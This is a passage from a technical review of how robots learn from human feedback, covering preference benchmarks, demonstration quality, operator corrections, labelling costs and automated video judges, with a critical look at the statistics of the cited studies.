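Two benchmarks from the same group at Tongji University treat disagreement in opposite ways. *RobotEQ-Video* leaves out the actions on which its annotators disagreed. It reports more than 100,000 human judgements and more than 16,000 final labels. If each action received four judgements, the annotators judged at least 25,000 actions and the researchers dropped about a third of them.

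Discarding disputed actions gives a model a clear standard to meet, but the model is never tested on cases where people are divided, which are also those where a household robot might need to ask. People still disagree about some of the remaining actions. In the real videos, the average human score was 91.5% when measured against the majority's label, but only 83.1% against individual annotators' answers. The benchmark reports both kinds of score for each AI model, so it keeps some of the information about individuals.

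In the second benchmark, from *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at the same 1,800 scenes and chose among five possible robot actions in each. The researchers had already removed socially unreasonable actions, so they treat the remaining differences between people as preferences. Participants could choose several actions if they liked them equally, and chose 2.24 on average.

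To measure noise in each person's answers, the researchers showed everyone 20 of the scenes twice without telling them, and counted how many of the 100 choices to accept or reject an action stayed the same. People with more consistent answers count for more in the benchmark's overall scores.

Repeating a scene can separate slips from stable answers, but it cannot show whether a stable answer reflects what the participant wants or a misreading of the scene. Someone who mistakes a sleeping man for a man reading will probably do so twice. The researchers could check for this by asking participants to describe a few scenes before choosing an action. Consistency is also only a rough measure of how careful participants are, because they may change their minds between the two rounds or remember their earlier answers.

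Which of the two designs is right depends on the question. Robots need a common rule on whether they may push a stranger's wheelchair without asking, and a benchmark should not reward a robot for finding the one user who approves. But the person who has to listen should decide whether a robot chats while it tidies up.

### Predicting a person from a questionnaire

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether information about a person helps a model predict their choices. Twenty volunteers each answered 78 questions about their background, personality, empathy, independence and trust in robots, and the researchers selected the ten whose answers differed most. Eighteen vision-language models then predicted each selected person's choices with and without that person's answers.

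With the best profile, the models' overall scores rose by 2 to 17 percentage points. These gains overstate what a robot could expect in practice, because the researchers tried nine individual traits and the complete profile for each participant and model, then reported whichever scored highest on the same scenes. A robot in a new home would have to choose a profile before knowing which one worked.

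Some profiles made predictions much worse. Without a profile, one model scored 57% for the second participant. It scored between 42% and 47% with any single trait, and 70% with the complete profile. For the third participant, another model did worse with every profile than with none.

The scoring method can also reward models for naming more actions. Half of the score depends on whether the model names at least one action that the person chose, and the other half on how well the two sets of actions match. A program that selected all five actions every time would always earn the first half. Because people chose 2.24 actions on average, it would score roughly 77% to 81% overall, above the 74.8% that the best model scored with a profile. Some of the gains from adding a profile may therefore come from models naming more actions, not from predicting the person's choices more accurately. In the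 paper's example of a wheelchair user at a tourist site, a model named one action without the profile and three with it.

Past choices may predict a participant's answers better than personality does. In another test, a separate expert model compared a predicting model's errors on 100 scenes with the participant's real answers and wrote lessons from them. The predicting model used these lessons on 850 other scenes. Scores for five models rose by 1.4 to 8.9 points compared with using the best profile. This result is more convincing than the profile comparison because the lessons came from different scenes from those used to score the models, although the lessons could include general advice about the test, such as to choose more actions.

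### Carrying out one person's wishes

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot that knows what its owner wants can do it, using a simulated arm, household objects and 37 preferences written by the researchers. Some concern movement, such as keeping away from the stove, and some concern skill, such as placing a mug with its handle facing outward. Others describe the user, so a robot told that someone likes to protect table surfaces should put the mug on a coaster.

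Each prompt states the task and the preference separately. If the robot completes the task, the benchmark scores how well it followed the preference as 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. A failed task scores 0. The researchers tested six existing VLAs, then trained the strongest, π0.5, on demonstrations that followed the preferences. The table gives π0.5's results.

| Test of π0.5 | Task completed | Preference followed |
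|---|---|---|
| Movement preferences, before training | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill preferences, before training | 100% | 25.0% |
| User descriptions, before training | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| All preferences, after training, familiar layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| All preferences, after training, new layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% |

Before training, the robot usually completed the task, but as if nobody had stated a preference. Its movement and skill scores exactly match what it would get if every completed task earned the lowest mark above zero. It would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark that recorded only success.

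Training on demonstrations largely solved this in familiar layouts, but much of the improvement disappeared when the objects were arranged differently. In another experiment with a fixed number of demonstrations, spreading them over more layouts worked better than recording more in each. Adding demonstrations without a preference also helped, perhaps because they show the robot which movements are part of the task and which are the person's preference.

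People don't always state their wishes directly. One set of prompts replaced "speed up" with a remark that guests would use the items immediately. A robot trained only on demonstrations with preferences scored 43% for following these hints, compared with 70% for one whose training also included ordinary tasks. However, the broader training lowered success on tasks with movement preferences from 90% to 67%.

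Combining preferences was even harder. After learning two preferences separately, the robot followed both together in 25% of attempts. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot followed the task 33% of the time, the preference 29% of the time and neither 38% of the time. Li and colleagues did not test whether the robot could recognise the conflict and ask what to do.

These experiments provide little evidence about how a robot would discover an unstated wish from a person's comparisons or corrections, because the prompt always describes the wish or hints at it. Fifteen people rated the preferences as plausible, with an average of 8.35 out of 10, but none of them lived with a robot that followed their own preferences.

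A self-driving car faces a similar problem when one passenger likes to keep three seconds behind the car in front and another is happy with one and a half. At 100 km/h, those gaps are about 83 and 42 metres. A car could learn each passenger's choice from their trips, but people in the car behind or on the crossing have not agreed to it. A personalised driving model therefore needs a minimum gap that no passenger's labels can change, and it must apply the passenger's preference only to paths that are already safe. If it handled conflicts as the simulated arm did, it might fail both to speed up for a passenger in a hurry and to give way properly.

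## Operator skill in demonstrations and corrections

Operators need to perform a movement well to demonstrate it, because the policy learns to reproduce what they do, whereas someone comparing two clips only needs to recognise a good movement. The usual method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to output the action the operator took, given the camera image recorded at that moment. It doesn't separate the parts of the movement that served the task from the parts that didn't, so the policy is also trained to copy wobbles, needless detours and second tries at a grasp.

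An operator's hesitation can make the learned policy stall. Suppose an operator pauses for a second above a mug before closing the gripper, and the system records 20 actions a second. The image barely changes during the pause, so the recording pairs nearly the same image with 20 examples of "stay still" and one of "close". A policy that always takes the most common action will never close the gripper. One that samples actions in the recorded proportions will wait a second on average, and more than three seconds about one time in 20.

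### Two ways round a vase

Skilled operators can also cause trouble if they do the same task differently. Suppose two people steer a robot arm to the same shelf, with a vase in the way. One always passes 10 cm to the left of the vase's centre and the other 10 cm to the right, and neither touches it.

A simple policy outputs one position for each image and trains to minimise the squared distance from what the operators did. If it outputs x centimetres to the right of centre, its average error is

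½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100

The error is smallest at x = 0, so the policy drives the arm straight into the vase. Following either operator's route would give an error of 200, twice the error at x = 0. More recordings from the same two people don't change this result, and if three quarters of the recordings pass on the left, the policy aims 5 cm left of centre and may still hit the vase. A policy that predicts a single bell curve has the same problem, because the curve's peak is between the two routes.

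To keep the routes apart, a policy must be able to give high probability to two separate movements and low probability to everything between them. A VLA that outputs discrete tokens can do this by assigning half the probability to a "left" token and half to a "right" one. A mixture policy predicts several bell curves and picks one. A diffusion policy refines random numbers into a movement over a series of steps, and different starting numbers lead to different routes.

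Even these policies can steer the arm left, then right, then left again while it is still in front of the vase if they select a new action 20 times a second. Many systems therefore predict a sequence of actions and carry out several before selecting again, which gives the arm time to move well to one side.

A policy that learns operators' different habits without averaging them also learns the bad ones. If one operator in four knocks the vase, a diffusion policy that accurately reproduces the demonstrations will knock it about a quarter of the time.

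### robomimic and the mixed-operator penalty

The best-known early measurements come from robomimic, a set of simulated tasks and recordings that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. One proficient operator recorded 200 demonstrations for each of several tasks. A separate dataset held 300 demonstrations, 50 from each of six people of varying skill.

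On a task of fitting a square nut over a peg, a plain network trained on the proficient operator's recordings succeeded about 79% of the time, compared with 53% for one trained on the mixed group's. For a recurrent network, which also keeps a memory of recent observations, the figures were 84% and 78%. On an easier task, moving a can, the plain network succeeded 95% of the time with the proficient operator's data and 86% with the mixed group's, while the recurrent network reached 100% with both. Memory plausibly helps because the policy's next action can then depend on whether it has already paused or started round one side of an obstacle.

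The mixed dataset was 50% larger, so the extra recordings did not make up for the mixture. But the comparison can't separate the effect of skill from that of consistency, since one person is bound to be more consistent than six. Mandlekar and colleagues also sorted the six operators into "better", "okay" and "worse" pairs, with 100 demonstrations from each pair. Policies trained on the better pair's recordings generally succeeded more often than those trained on the worse pair's. This is closer to a test of skill, though each group had only two people. These results predate diffusion policies and VLAs.

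### Estimating each operator's expertise

In robomimic, the researchers had to know who the better operators were. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) tried to work it out from the recordings in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, whose method is known as ILEED. It assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same good policy π, with varying success. When there are n possible actions, the probability that a demonstrator takes action a in situation s is

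P(a) = ρ·π(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/n

where ρ is the person's expertise in that situation. At ρ = 1 they follow the good policy exactly, and at ρ = 0 they act at random. The program describes each person and each situation with a short list of numbers and calculates ρ from how well the two lists match, so someone can be an expert at reaching and a beginner at grasping. It learns the policy and the expertise together, by looking for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable.

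Suppose there are four possible actions. One demonstrator with ρ = 0.9 closes the gripper, while two with ρ = 0.2 keep moving. Ordinary behaviour cloning would give "close" a probability of 33%, the share of demonstrators who chose it. Under ILEED's formula, the best-fitting policy gives it 65%.

The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, including robomimic recordings, simple grid games and chess, by 7% on average.

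Because it assumes one shared policy, it can underrate an operator whose approach is different but no worse. If five people pass the vase on the left and a sixth always passes on the right, the formula fits the recordings better by treating the sixth as acting at random than by learning that both routes work. TriTrust-PBRL can make the same error with preference labels by assigning negative trust to someone with unusual preferences.

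### What novices see and what the policy sees

An operator's recordings also depend on the equipment. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues tested this in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), using PointHand, a system for controlling a simulated five-fingered robot hand. The task was to put a mug in a box. Three groups of six novices saw the hand in different ways: as it really looks, as 11 dots at the fingertips and joints, or as the same dots with only those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. The dots don't block the view of the mug, and the highlighted ones brighten near it. Four experts, with experience in robot learning research or in operating robots in competitions, saw the hand as it really looks.

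Each person made 100 attempts after practising. Novices who saw the real hand succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts, those with all the dots highlighted in 352, and those with only the thumb and index finger highlighted in 441. The experts succeeded in 360 of 400. Success rates varied so much among the novices that the difference between 320 and 441 is only about 1.6 times its standard error. With six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance in how people were assigned.

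The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One kind of policy received a cloud of points from a depth camera, plus the robot's joint positions. The other received only the positions of the hand's dots and two points on the mug. The table shows how often each policy got the mug into the box within 400 steps, or 20 seconds. Some of the figures are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

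| Who gave the demonstrations | Policy sees the point cloud | Policy sees the dots |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, real hand | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Novices, real hand | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all dots highlighted | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger highlighted | 46.3% | 57.3% |

The most striking change, from 46.3% to 57.3%, came from the same novices' demonstrations. The two kinds of policy differed in the network that processed their observations as well as in what they observed, so the gain may not come from the dots alone. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that what operators see and what the policy observes should be designed together, and the speed of the policies supports this. When the policy observed the dots, the last group's demonstrations led the other novices' by 14 points within 200 steps. By 400 steps, they led those of novices who had seen an ordinary hand by only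 one point. The highlighting may therefore be more useful for helping novices produce more successful demonstrations than for making each demonstration more valuable.

Both kinds of policy did 8 to 16 points better when trained on the experts' demonstrations, even though every group supplied the same number and the researchers had discarded all the failures. So a novice's successful attempt still seems less useful for training than an expert's. This is rare direct evidence, but it comes from four experts, one of whom was the paper's first author. Their skill was in handling robots, and putting a mug in a box requires no professional expertise.

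Each result averages five training runs on different samples of demonstrations from the same people, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with new people. The simulator also helped the point-cloud policy by giving it information about where the mug was. On a physical robot, point-cloud policies trained on the three novice groups' data succeeded in 5, 6 and 7 of 10 trials, and the policy trained on the experts' data succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten trials per policy are too few to tell whether the experts' advantage had disappeared.

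### Corrections in place of more demonstrations

A demonstrator shows what a competent person does from a normal starting point. The policy's small errors soon take it to positions that no demonstrator visited, where it has nothing to copy. Corrections fill this gap because the operator takes over in those positions. The operators who trained the surgical robot SRT-H made mistakes on purpose to fill the same gap.

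*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data on eight tasks, from hanging a mug to preparing breakfast bowls with a two-armed robot on wheels. On the physical robots, the operator holds small motorised copies of the robot's arms, which move as the policy moves the robot. The operator takes control by touching a grip and returns it to the policy by letting go.

Policies trained on an initial set of demonstrations succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Adding 100 more demonstrations raised this to 58.3%. Adding 100 episodes with corrections, collected in four rounds with a newly trained policy each time, raised it to 93.9%. On a simulated task with a fridge and a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while the corrections raised it to 90%.

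The usual training method, HG-DAgger, copies only the stretches where the operator was in control, because the rest of each episode contains the robot's own mistakes. When Ai and colleagues trained a policy on full episodes of a simulated strawberry-picking task, it succeeded 10.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% when trained on the corrections alone. The full recordings can still be useful for training a reward model, which needs bad examples as well as good ones.

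In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to take over, but a motion-planning program with complete information about the scene made the corrective movements. Those results therefore show the value of corrections when the movements don't depend on a person's skill.

A smaller test on a real arm compared three operators with different levels of experience. Each supervised a mug-hanging robot for 25 episodes in each of three rounds, 225 episodes in all. The share of time they spent in control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third.

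These shares are cumulative, so they understate the change. If the rounds were about equally long and the starting figures describe the first round, the operators were in control for roughly 10%, 13% and 14% of the later rounds. By then, the person who had intervened twice as much as the others at the start intervened about as much as they did. This is encouraging for the use of less practised operators, but three people on one task can't show how experience affects the result. The shares may have fallen because the policy improved, or because the operators became quicker at correcting it or more willing to let small errors pass.

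### When people take over

Learning algorithms often treat an intervention as a sign that the robot was going wrong, and the lack of one as approval. Both inferences depend on the supervisor's judgement, which changes with how well the robot has performed so far.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole. The robot followed a script that got 75% of the attempts right for half the participants and 25% for the other half, but participants believed it was learning from them.

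People corrected the competent robot sooner. When it moved by the most direct route, they stepped in with 14% of the path left, compared with less than 5% for the incompetent one. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust a competent robot for longer. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

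The paper also concludes that people missed more of the necessary corrections with the incompetent robot (11%) than with the competent one (3%), but its figures are inconsistent. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people had missed 11% of those, they would have left about five failures uncorrected alongside some 16 successes, so about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts would have been failures. The paper reports 4%. The figures for both robots are consistent if the paper swapped the share of failures that people missed with the share of uncorrected attempts that failed. For the incompetent robot, missing 4% of 48 failures leaves two uncorrected, which is about 11% of the uncorrected attempts. People would then have missed 4% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7% of the competent one's, the reverse of the published conclusion. The finding that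 people made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot may have the same flaw.

When the robot performed poorly, the lack of a correction was weaker evidence that an attempt had succeeded. Most of its attempts failed, so even an attentive supervisor left a fair number of failures uncorrected.

### Why late takeovers mislead the learner

Timing a correction is a skill in its own right because it affects what the robot learns. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) illustrates this with a car drifting out of its lane towards a tree. A supervisor who takes the wheel as soon as the drift begins records how to stay in the lane, but one who waits until the last moment records only how to swerve away from a tree. The car then doesn't learn to stay in its lane, so it will keep drifting and need rescuing again.

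They measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, with a trained program as the supervisor. The same program supplied the corrections for every dataset, and the datasets were the same size, but it took over after short, average or long delays. HG-DAgger policies scored 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343 respectively, so even perfectly executed corrections were less useful the later they came.

A late takeover does further damage if the program treats everything outside a short window before the takeover as good behaviour, because any drift before that window then counts as approved. Xia and colleagues' method, which marks the ten steps before a takeover as undesirable, has a milder form of this weakness. A longer window would include the drift but would also mark harmless driving before it as undesirable.

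Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash had happened or was unavoidable). A program then uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. If one supervisor took over at level 3, the errors before the takeover must have added up to at least 3. If another supervisor was watching for level 2 errors and didn't take over, the errors in that stretch must have added up to less than 2, so the first stretch was worse. If the second supervisor would have tolerated more error than the first, the two stretches can't be ranked. The program fits a cost to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy learns to avoid high-cost actions while imitating the corrections.

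With human supervisors in a simple highway simulation, this cut the share of drives that ended in a crash or off the road from 85% with HG-DAgger to 34%. On a roundabout the share fell from 36% to 24%. At a junction it fell only from 45% to 40%, and the car completed its turn about as often as with HG-DAgger. When the program used the delay level that supervisors had been told to aim for instead of the one they reported, the highway figure rose from 34% to 58%.

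The method assumes that people become less attentive as a robot improves, but the supervisors in the shape-sorting study corrected the better robot sooner. Both could be true, because a robot that is good from the start may raise expectations during one session, while people who watch it succeed for weeks could become less attentive.

### Reading a takeover as a preference

Training a robot to imitate a correction relies on the assumption that the operator did the right thing. A more cautious assumption is that the operator's movement was better than what the robot was about to do. Even an awkward operator can meet that standard, for example by steering the robot around a vase it was about to hit.

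*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) derives two kinds of preference from each takeover. The first ranks the corrected path above the rest of the path the robot had planned. The second assumes that each moment leading up to the takeover was slightly worse than the one before. The 876 corrections came from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm that picked up and placed objects.

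Preferences from before the takeover predicted when a person would step in with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for preferences taken step by step from the correction. Preferences from the correction were better at showing where the person wanted the object to go. Combining the two did well at both tasks, and worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot on the result, so its effect on a robot's behaviour is unknown.

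Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, trained policies from an operator's corrections. Their program shows the operator the robot's predicted path for the next second, so that the operator can step in before anything goes wrong. When the operator steps in, the program records the operator's action as better than the robot's at that moment and at the next few predicted positions. One early correction can teach the policy about dangers that the robot never reached.

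The policy trains on these preferences with a loss similar to DPO's, but without a frozen reference copy of the policy, and it also imitates the operator. In a driving simulator with a human supervisor, it reached its destination in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, and the human was in control for 29% of those steps. The best of the other methods reached the destination in 46% of test drives, with the human in control for 49% of training steps.

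In tests with a program as the supervisor, the full method, which combines imitation and preferences, succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for preferences alone. A preference indicates which of two actions is better, but both can be poor, so the policy still needs good movements to copy. Extending the preferences too far into the future also reduced performance, because the right action now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues assume throughout that the expert's correction is the best one possible, so the experiments don't show how the method performs with a clumsy operator.

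### Corrections and outcomes together in RECAP

*A VLA That Learns from Experience* (2025) describes RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for training robots on both corrections and task outcomes. The robot starts with a policy trained on demonstrations and attempts the task by itself. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert teleoperator steps in to correct the robot.

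A separate network, the value function, learns from the outcome labels to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished, with a large penalty for failure. The program uses these estimates to judge each stretch of movement. Suppose the estimate is 100 steps, and 50 steps later it is 30. The robot has saved 20 steps, so its actions in that stretch were better than usual. If the later estimate is 80 instead, the robot has lost 30 steps.

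The program labels each action good or bad according to whether this saving exceeds a threshold. The policy uses this label much as Torne and colleagues' policies use a score. It trains on all the recordings, and when the robot is deployed, it always receives the label "good". A demonstrator's long hesitation can now be labeled bad instead of being treated as a correct action.

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on real robots that folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The company measured these gains itself, and they come from corrections and outcome labels together. The policy also improved in one laundry test that used no corrections, so the outcome labels account for at least some of the gain.

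However, RECAP labels every expert correction as good, whatever the value function estimates. A slow or clumsy correction would therefore enter training as an example of what to do, so during corrections the method depends on the teleoperator's skill as much as ordinary imitation does.

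## The cost of physical feedback and the use of automated judges

Suppose a company wants 10,000 preference labels for a robot that clears tables. Watching two 30-second clips takes a minute, so one annotator needs about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to see every pair once. If the robot makes 10,000 two-minute runs to supply the recordings, it operates for about 333 hours. A one-minute reset after each run raises the total to 500 hours, not counting repairs.

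The company can save robot time by reusing recordings. Each two-minute run contains four separate 30-second clips, so 5,000 runs provide two new clips for each of 10,000 comparisons. Annotators' time is harder to save. If they need to see whole runs, watching 10,000 pairs takes 667 hours.

### What drives up the cost

Collecting repeat labels and hiring experts each multiply the cost of watching. In the table, $15 an hour is the low end of what Micro1 advertises for evaluating robots, and $150 is an assumed rate for a specialist.

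| 10,000 comparisons | Hours of watching | At $15 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second clips, one annotator | 167 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 30-second clips, three annotators | 500 | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| Two-minute runs, three annotators | 2,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Ten-minute runs, three annotators | 10,000 | $150,000 | $1.5 million |

The longest runs take 60 times as many hours as the quickest option, but each annotator's choice provides at most one bit of information. Playing the video at double speed halves the viewing time but makes a brief knock easier to miss.

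Long tasks also waste robot time, because many runs fail before the later stages. If a task has five stages and the robot completes each one 80% of the time, only 41% of runs reach the last stage, so the company needs about 2.4 runs for each recording of that stage.

Examples of rare failures take even longer to collect. If the robot breaks a glass once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 runs will produce about ten breakages. Collecting 500 would take half a million runs, or nearly two years of continuous work for one robot, even if resets took no time.

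### Choosing better questions

A program can reduce the number of comparisons by choosing informative ones. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a method that keeps track of many candidate reward functions and gives more weight to those that explain the person's answers so far. For each possible question, it calculates how much the answer should reveal about which candidate is right:

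information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward were known

Suppose two clips are almost identical, so every candidate reward gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. Knowing the true reward would not make the answer easier to predict, so the answer provides 0 bits of information about the reward. For another pair, half the candidates give the first clip a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is again 50%, but the answer would help to separate the two groups and provides 0.71 bits. A program that selects pairs only because their average prediction is near 50%, as PEBBLE usually does, would rate the two pairs equally.

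According to Bıyık, this method made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier ways of choosing questions. It also led to a rule for when to stop asking them. If a tenfold reduction applied to the table-clearing robot, 1,000 comparisons would be enough, and one annotator could watch them in 17 hours. That estimate is optimistic for a large neural network, which can represent far more possible rewards than a formula with a few weights. Choosing pairs also doesn't reduce robot time if the robot must first complete all the runs the program chooses from.

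Choosing questions takes time because the program has to search for the best one after every answer. Bıyık and his collaborators therefore developed a way to choose questions in batches, using a formula that favours informative pairs but makes similar pairs unlikely to appear in the same batch. They also found ways to learn more from each viewing, such as letting people say how strongly they prefer a clip. With spoken or written comments, a person needs to watch only one trajectory at a time, and learning took almost half as long as with comparisons.

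### Learning which features matter

An ordinary reward model has to learn from the same labels both which parts of the image matter and how much reward to assign them. With few labels, it can base the reward on something irrelevant, such as the background. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RAPL, a method that uses human feedback only to learn which visual features matter.

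RAPL starts with a vision encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. A person ranks three videos, say i above j above k. RAPL takes this to mean that j resembles i more than k does, and adjusts the encoder so that the distances between the videos agree. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with distance d in place of reward:

P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / [exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))]

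The program measures the distance between two videos with optimal transport, which matches their frames so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Two recordings of the same movement can then be close even if one robot moves a little later than the other. The adjusted encoder also supplies the reward, which is higher for frames that closely match a video of behaviour the person likes.

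In a simulated task with synthetic rankings, a robot arm had to push two objects together to a target. RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time after 150 rankings and 45% after 25. An ordinary reward model reached no more than about 10% with 150, and doubling its labels helped only slightly. But RAPL's reward also used ten expert videos, which an ordinary reward model doesn't need, so the number of rankings understates the human input RAPL requires.

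The best-known result comes from three tasks on a real robot arm: lifting a cup by its handle, holding a bag of chips by its edges, and picking up a fork by its handle and placing it gently in a bowl. For each task, the researchers trained a policy on 100 demonstrations that included good and bad habits. A user then gave 20 rankings of the policy's recorded attempts. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to generate 200 synthetic rankings, on which the researchers trained the policy with DPO.

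The user judged each finished policy in 15 arrangements of the objects. The table shows how often its behaviour was acceptable.

| Rankings used | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 100 from a person | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 20 from a person, expanded by RAPL | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| 20 from a person, expanded by an ordinary reward model | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 60 from a person, expanded by an ordinary reward model | 70% | 40% | 40% |

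The claim that RAPL needs a fifth as much human preference data is based on comparing its 20 rankings with the 100 made by hand. Both sets produced acceptable behaviour 67% of the time on average, although RAPL did worse with the fork. With 15 trials per task, a difference of ten percentage points amounts to one or two trials. Tian and colleagues did not train a policy directly on 20 or 50 hand-made rankings, so 100 may be more than the task required.

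Using 20 rankings instead of 100 saves a modest amount of time at this scale. The team needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task, so collecting 80 fewer saves a little over three hours of an eight-hour day. Someone still has to record the 100 demonstrations. The saving would matter more for a company that had to learn the habits of a thousand households.

### Language models as a crowd

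Automated judges go further and replace most of the human comparisons. For example, *GRAPE* (2024) trains robot policies on preferences derived from a model. These preferences are cheap to produce, but the robot learns the model's systematic errors along with its good judgements.

One response is to combine several language models into a crowd, an idea that Wang, Zhao and colleagues first put forward in 2024 and use in *PrefCLM* (2025). Each model writes a short program that scores a whole trajectory, working from a description of the task and of the simulator's data, not from watching the robot. One program may give most weight to a smooth path and another to the accuracy of the final position, even if copies of the same model wrote both.

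PrefCLM combines the scores in a way that takes account of how strongly each program favours a clip. It scales each program's two scores to add up to 1, then sets aside part of that program's vote as "undecided":

undecided share = 0.3 × (1 − difference between the two scores)

The rest of the vote goes to the two clips in proportion to their scores. Suppose one program scores clips A and B at 0.8 and 0.2, while two others score them at 0.45 and 0.55. A majority vote would choose B by two to one, but PrefCLM gives A 68% of the combined support and B 30%, because the two programs that score B higher do so by only 0.1.

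In PrefCLM, Wang and colleagues used a crowd of ten GPT-4o models to answer 600 to 5,000 comparisons for each of six simulated tasks. On most tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained by a synthetic annotator that used an expert-written reward. In one version, a person compared 15 pairs at the start, and PrefCLM kept only the models' scoring programs that agreed well enough with those answers. This filtering helped most on the harder tasks.

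Results improved as the crowd grew from one model to three and then to ten, but twenty did hardly better than ten. We would expect this if the models, like people in a crowd, make some of the same mistakes. The formula for combining votes also assumes that each vote is independent evidence, which is doubtful for ten copies of one model.

Ten university staff and students tried the method with a feeding robot. They described what they wanted, then watched the robot and commented three times during training. When a user said the path to their mouth was too direct, for example, one language model could give smoothness more weight while another added a measure of how curved the path was. Participants rated the finished policy higher than one refined by a single language model. However, the scoring programs needed the positions of the spoon, arm and mouth, which are easy to get from a simulator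 but harder from a kitchen video.

### How Robometer judges a video

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that needs only video and a written instruction. It builds on a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. For each frame of a video, it estimates the robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and whether the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one better carries out the instruction.

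The training data contain more than a million labelled videos from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Some sources include several camera views or divide a long task into short ones, so there are fewer separate attempts than videos. For a successful demonstration, the progress target rises steadily with time, so a frame halfway through has a target of 0.5. This target takes little computation, but it can count a demonstrator's pauses as progress.

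Failed attempts have no such simple target, since a robot may carry a cup halfway to the shelf and then drop it. Liang and colleagues therefore use comparisons, which they make from existing recordings in three ways:

- They pair a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same task, or pair two attempts with different scores.
- They pair videos of two different tasks and use the instruction for only one. The video that matches the instruction is the better one.
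- They play part of a successful video backwards, so that a robot placing a cup appears to take it away again. The original is better than the reversed version.

None of these requires a new human preference label, but they do depend on earlier human work. For example, RoboArena's evaluators supplied some of the scores, and the researchers checked ten recordings from each source to find when the task had actually ended. The comparisons teach that success is better than failure and that the right task is better than the wrong one, but they provide little information about whether a successful robot handled the cup gently.

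Comparisons nevertheless made the judge much better at ranking attempts. The researchers tested it on recordings from robots and scenes outside the training data, with attempts sorted into failed, poor and successful. They scored its rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if the judge does no better than chance. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons without any failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and adding failures raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order.

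The strongest earlier model in the test, from *RoboReward* (2026), scored 0.50. *RoboReward* compared 22 models on recordings with human-checked labels and found that their accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. A model with a good average score can therefore perform poorly on the robot a company owns.

Robometer also worked as a reward for real robots. A policy that began with a 20% success rate reached 85% after less than 45 minutes of practice with Robometer, compared with 55% with the *RoboReward* model. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but didn't improve with RoboReward, which often assigned the maximum reward when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Each success rate comes from 20 trials. The automated judge removed the labelling, but people still had to reset the scene between attempts.

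Robometer compares two videos using only eight frames from each. In a 30-second clip, that is about one frame every four seconds, so a brief knock can fall between frames. Liang and colleagues also note that the model cannot measure contact force or grip stability, may miss rare kinds of failure, and has no separate output for safety.

### Judges that have seen too few failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), who helped develop RAPL, argue in *Position* that models like these are over-optimistic because they learn mostly from successful attempts. They urge researchers to collect and publish more recordings of failed, clumsy and dangerous behaviour.

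One study tested existing judges on runs and scores from RoboArena. It compared three models: ReWiND, trained on successful demonstrations and reversed videos; GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5; and Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to estimate progress. For every pair of runs with different human scores, the study checked whether each model ranked the run with the higher human score first.

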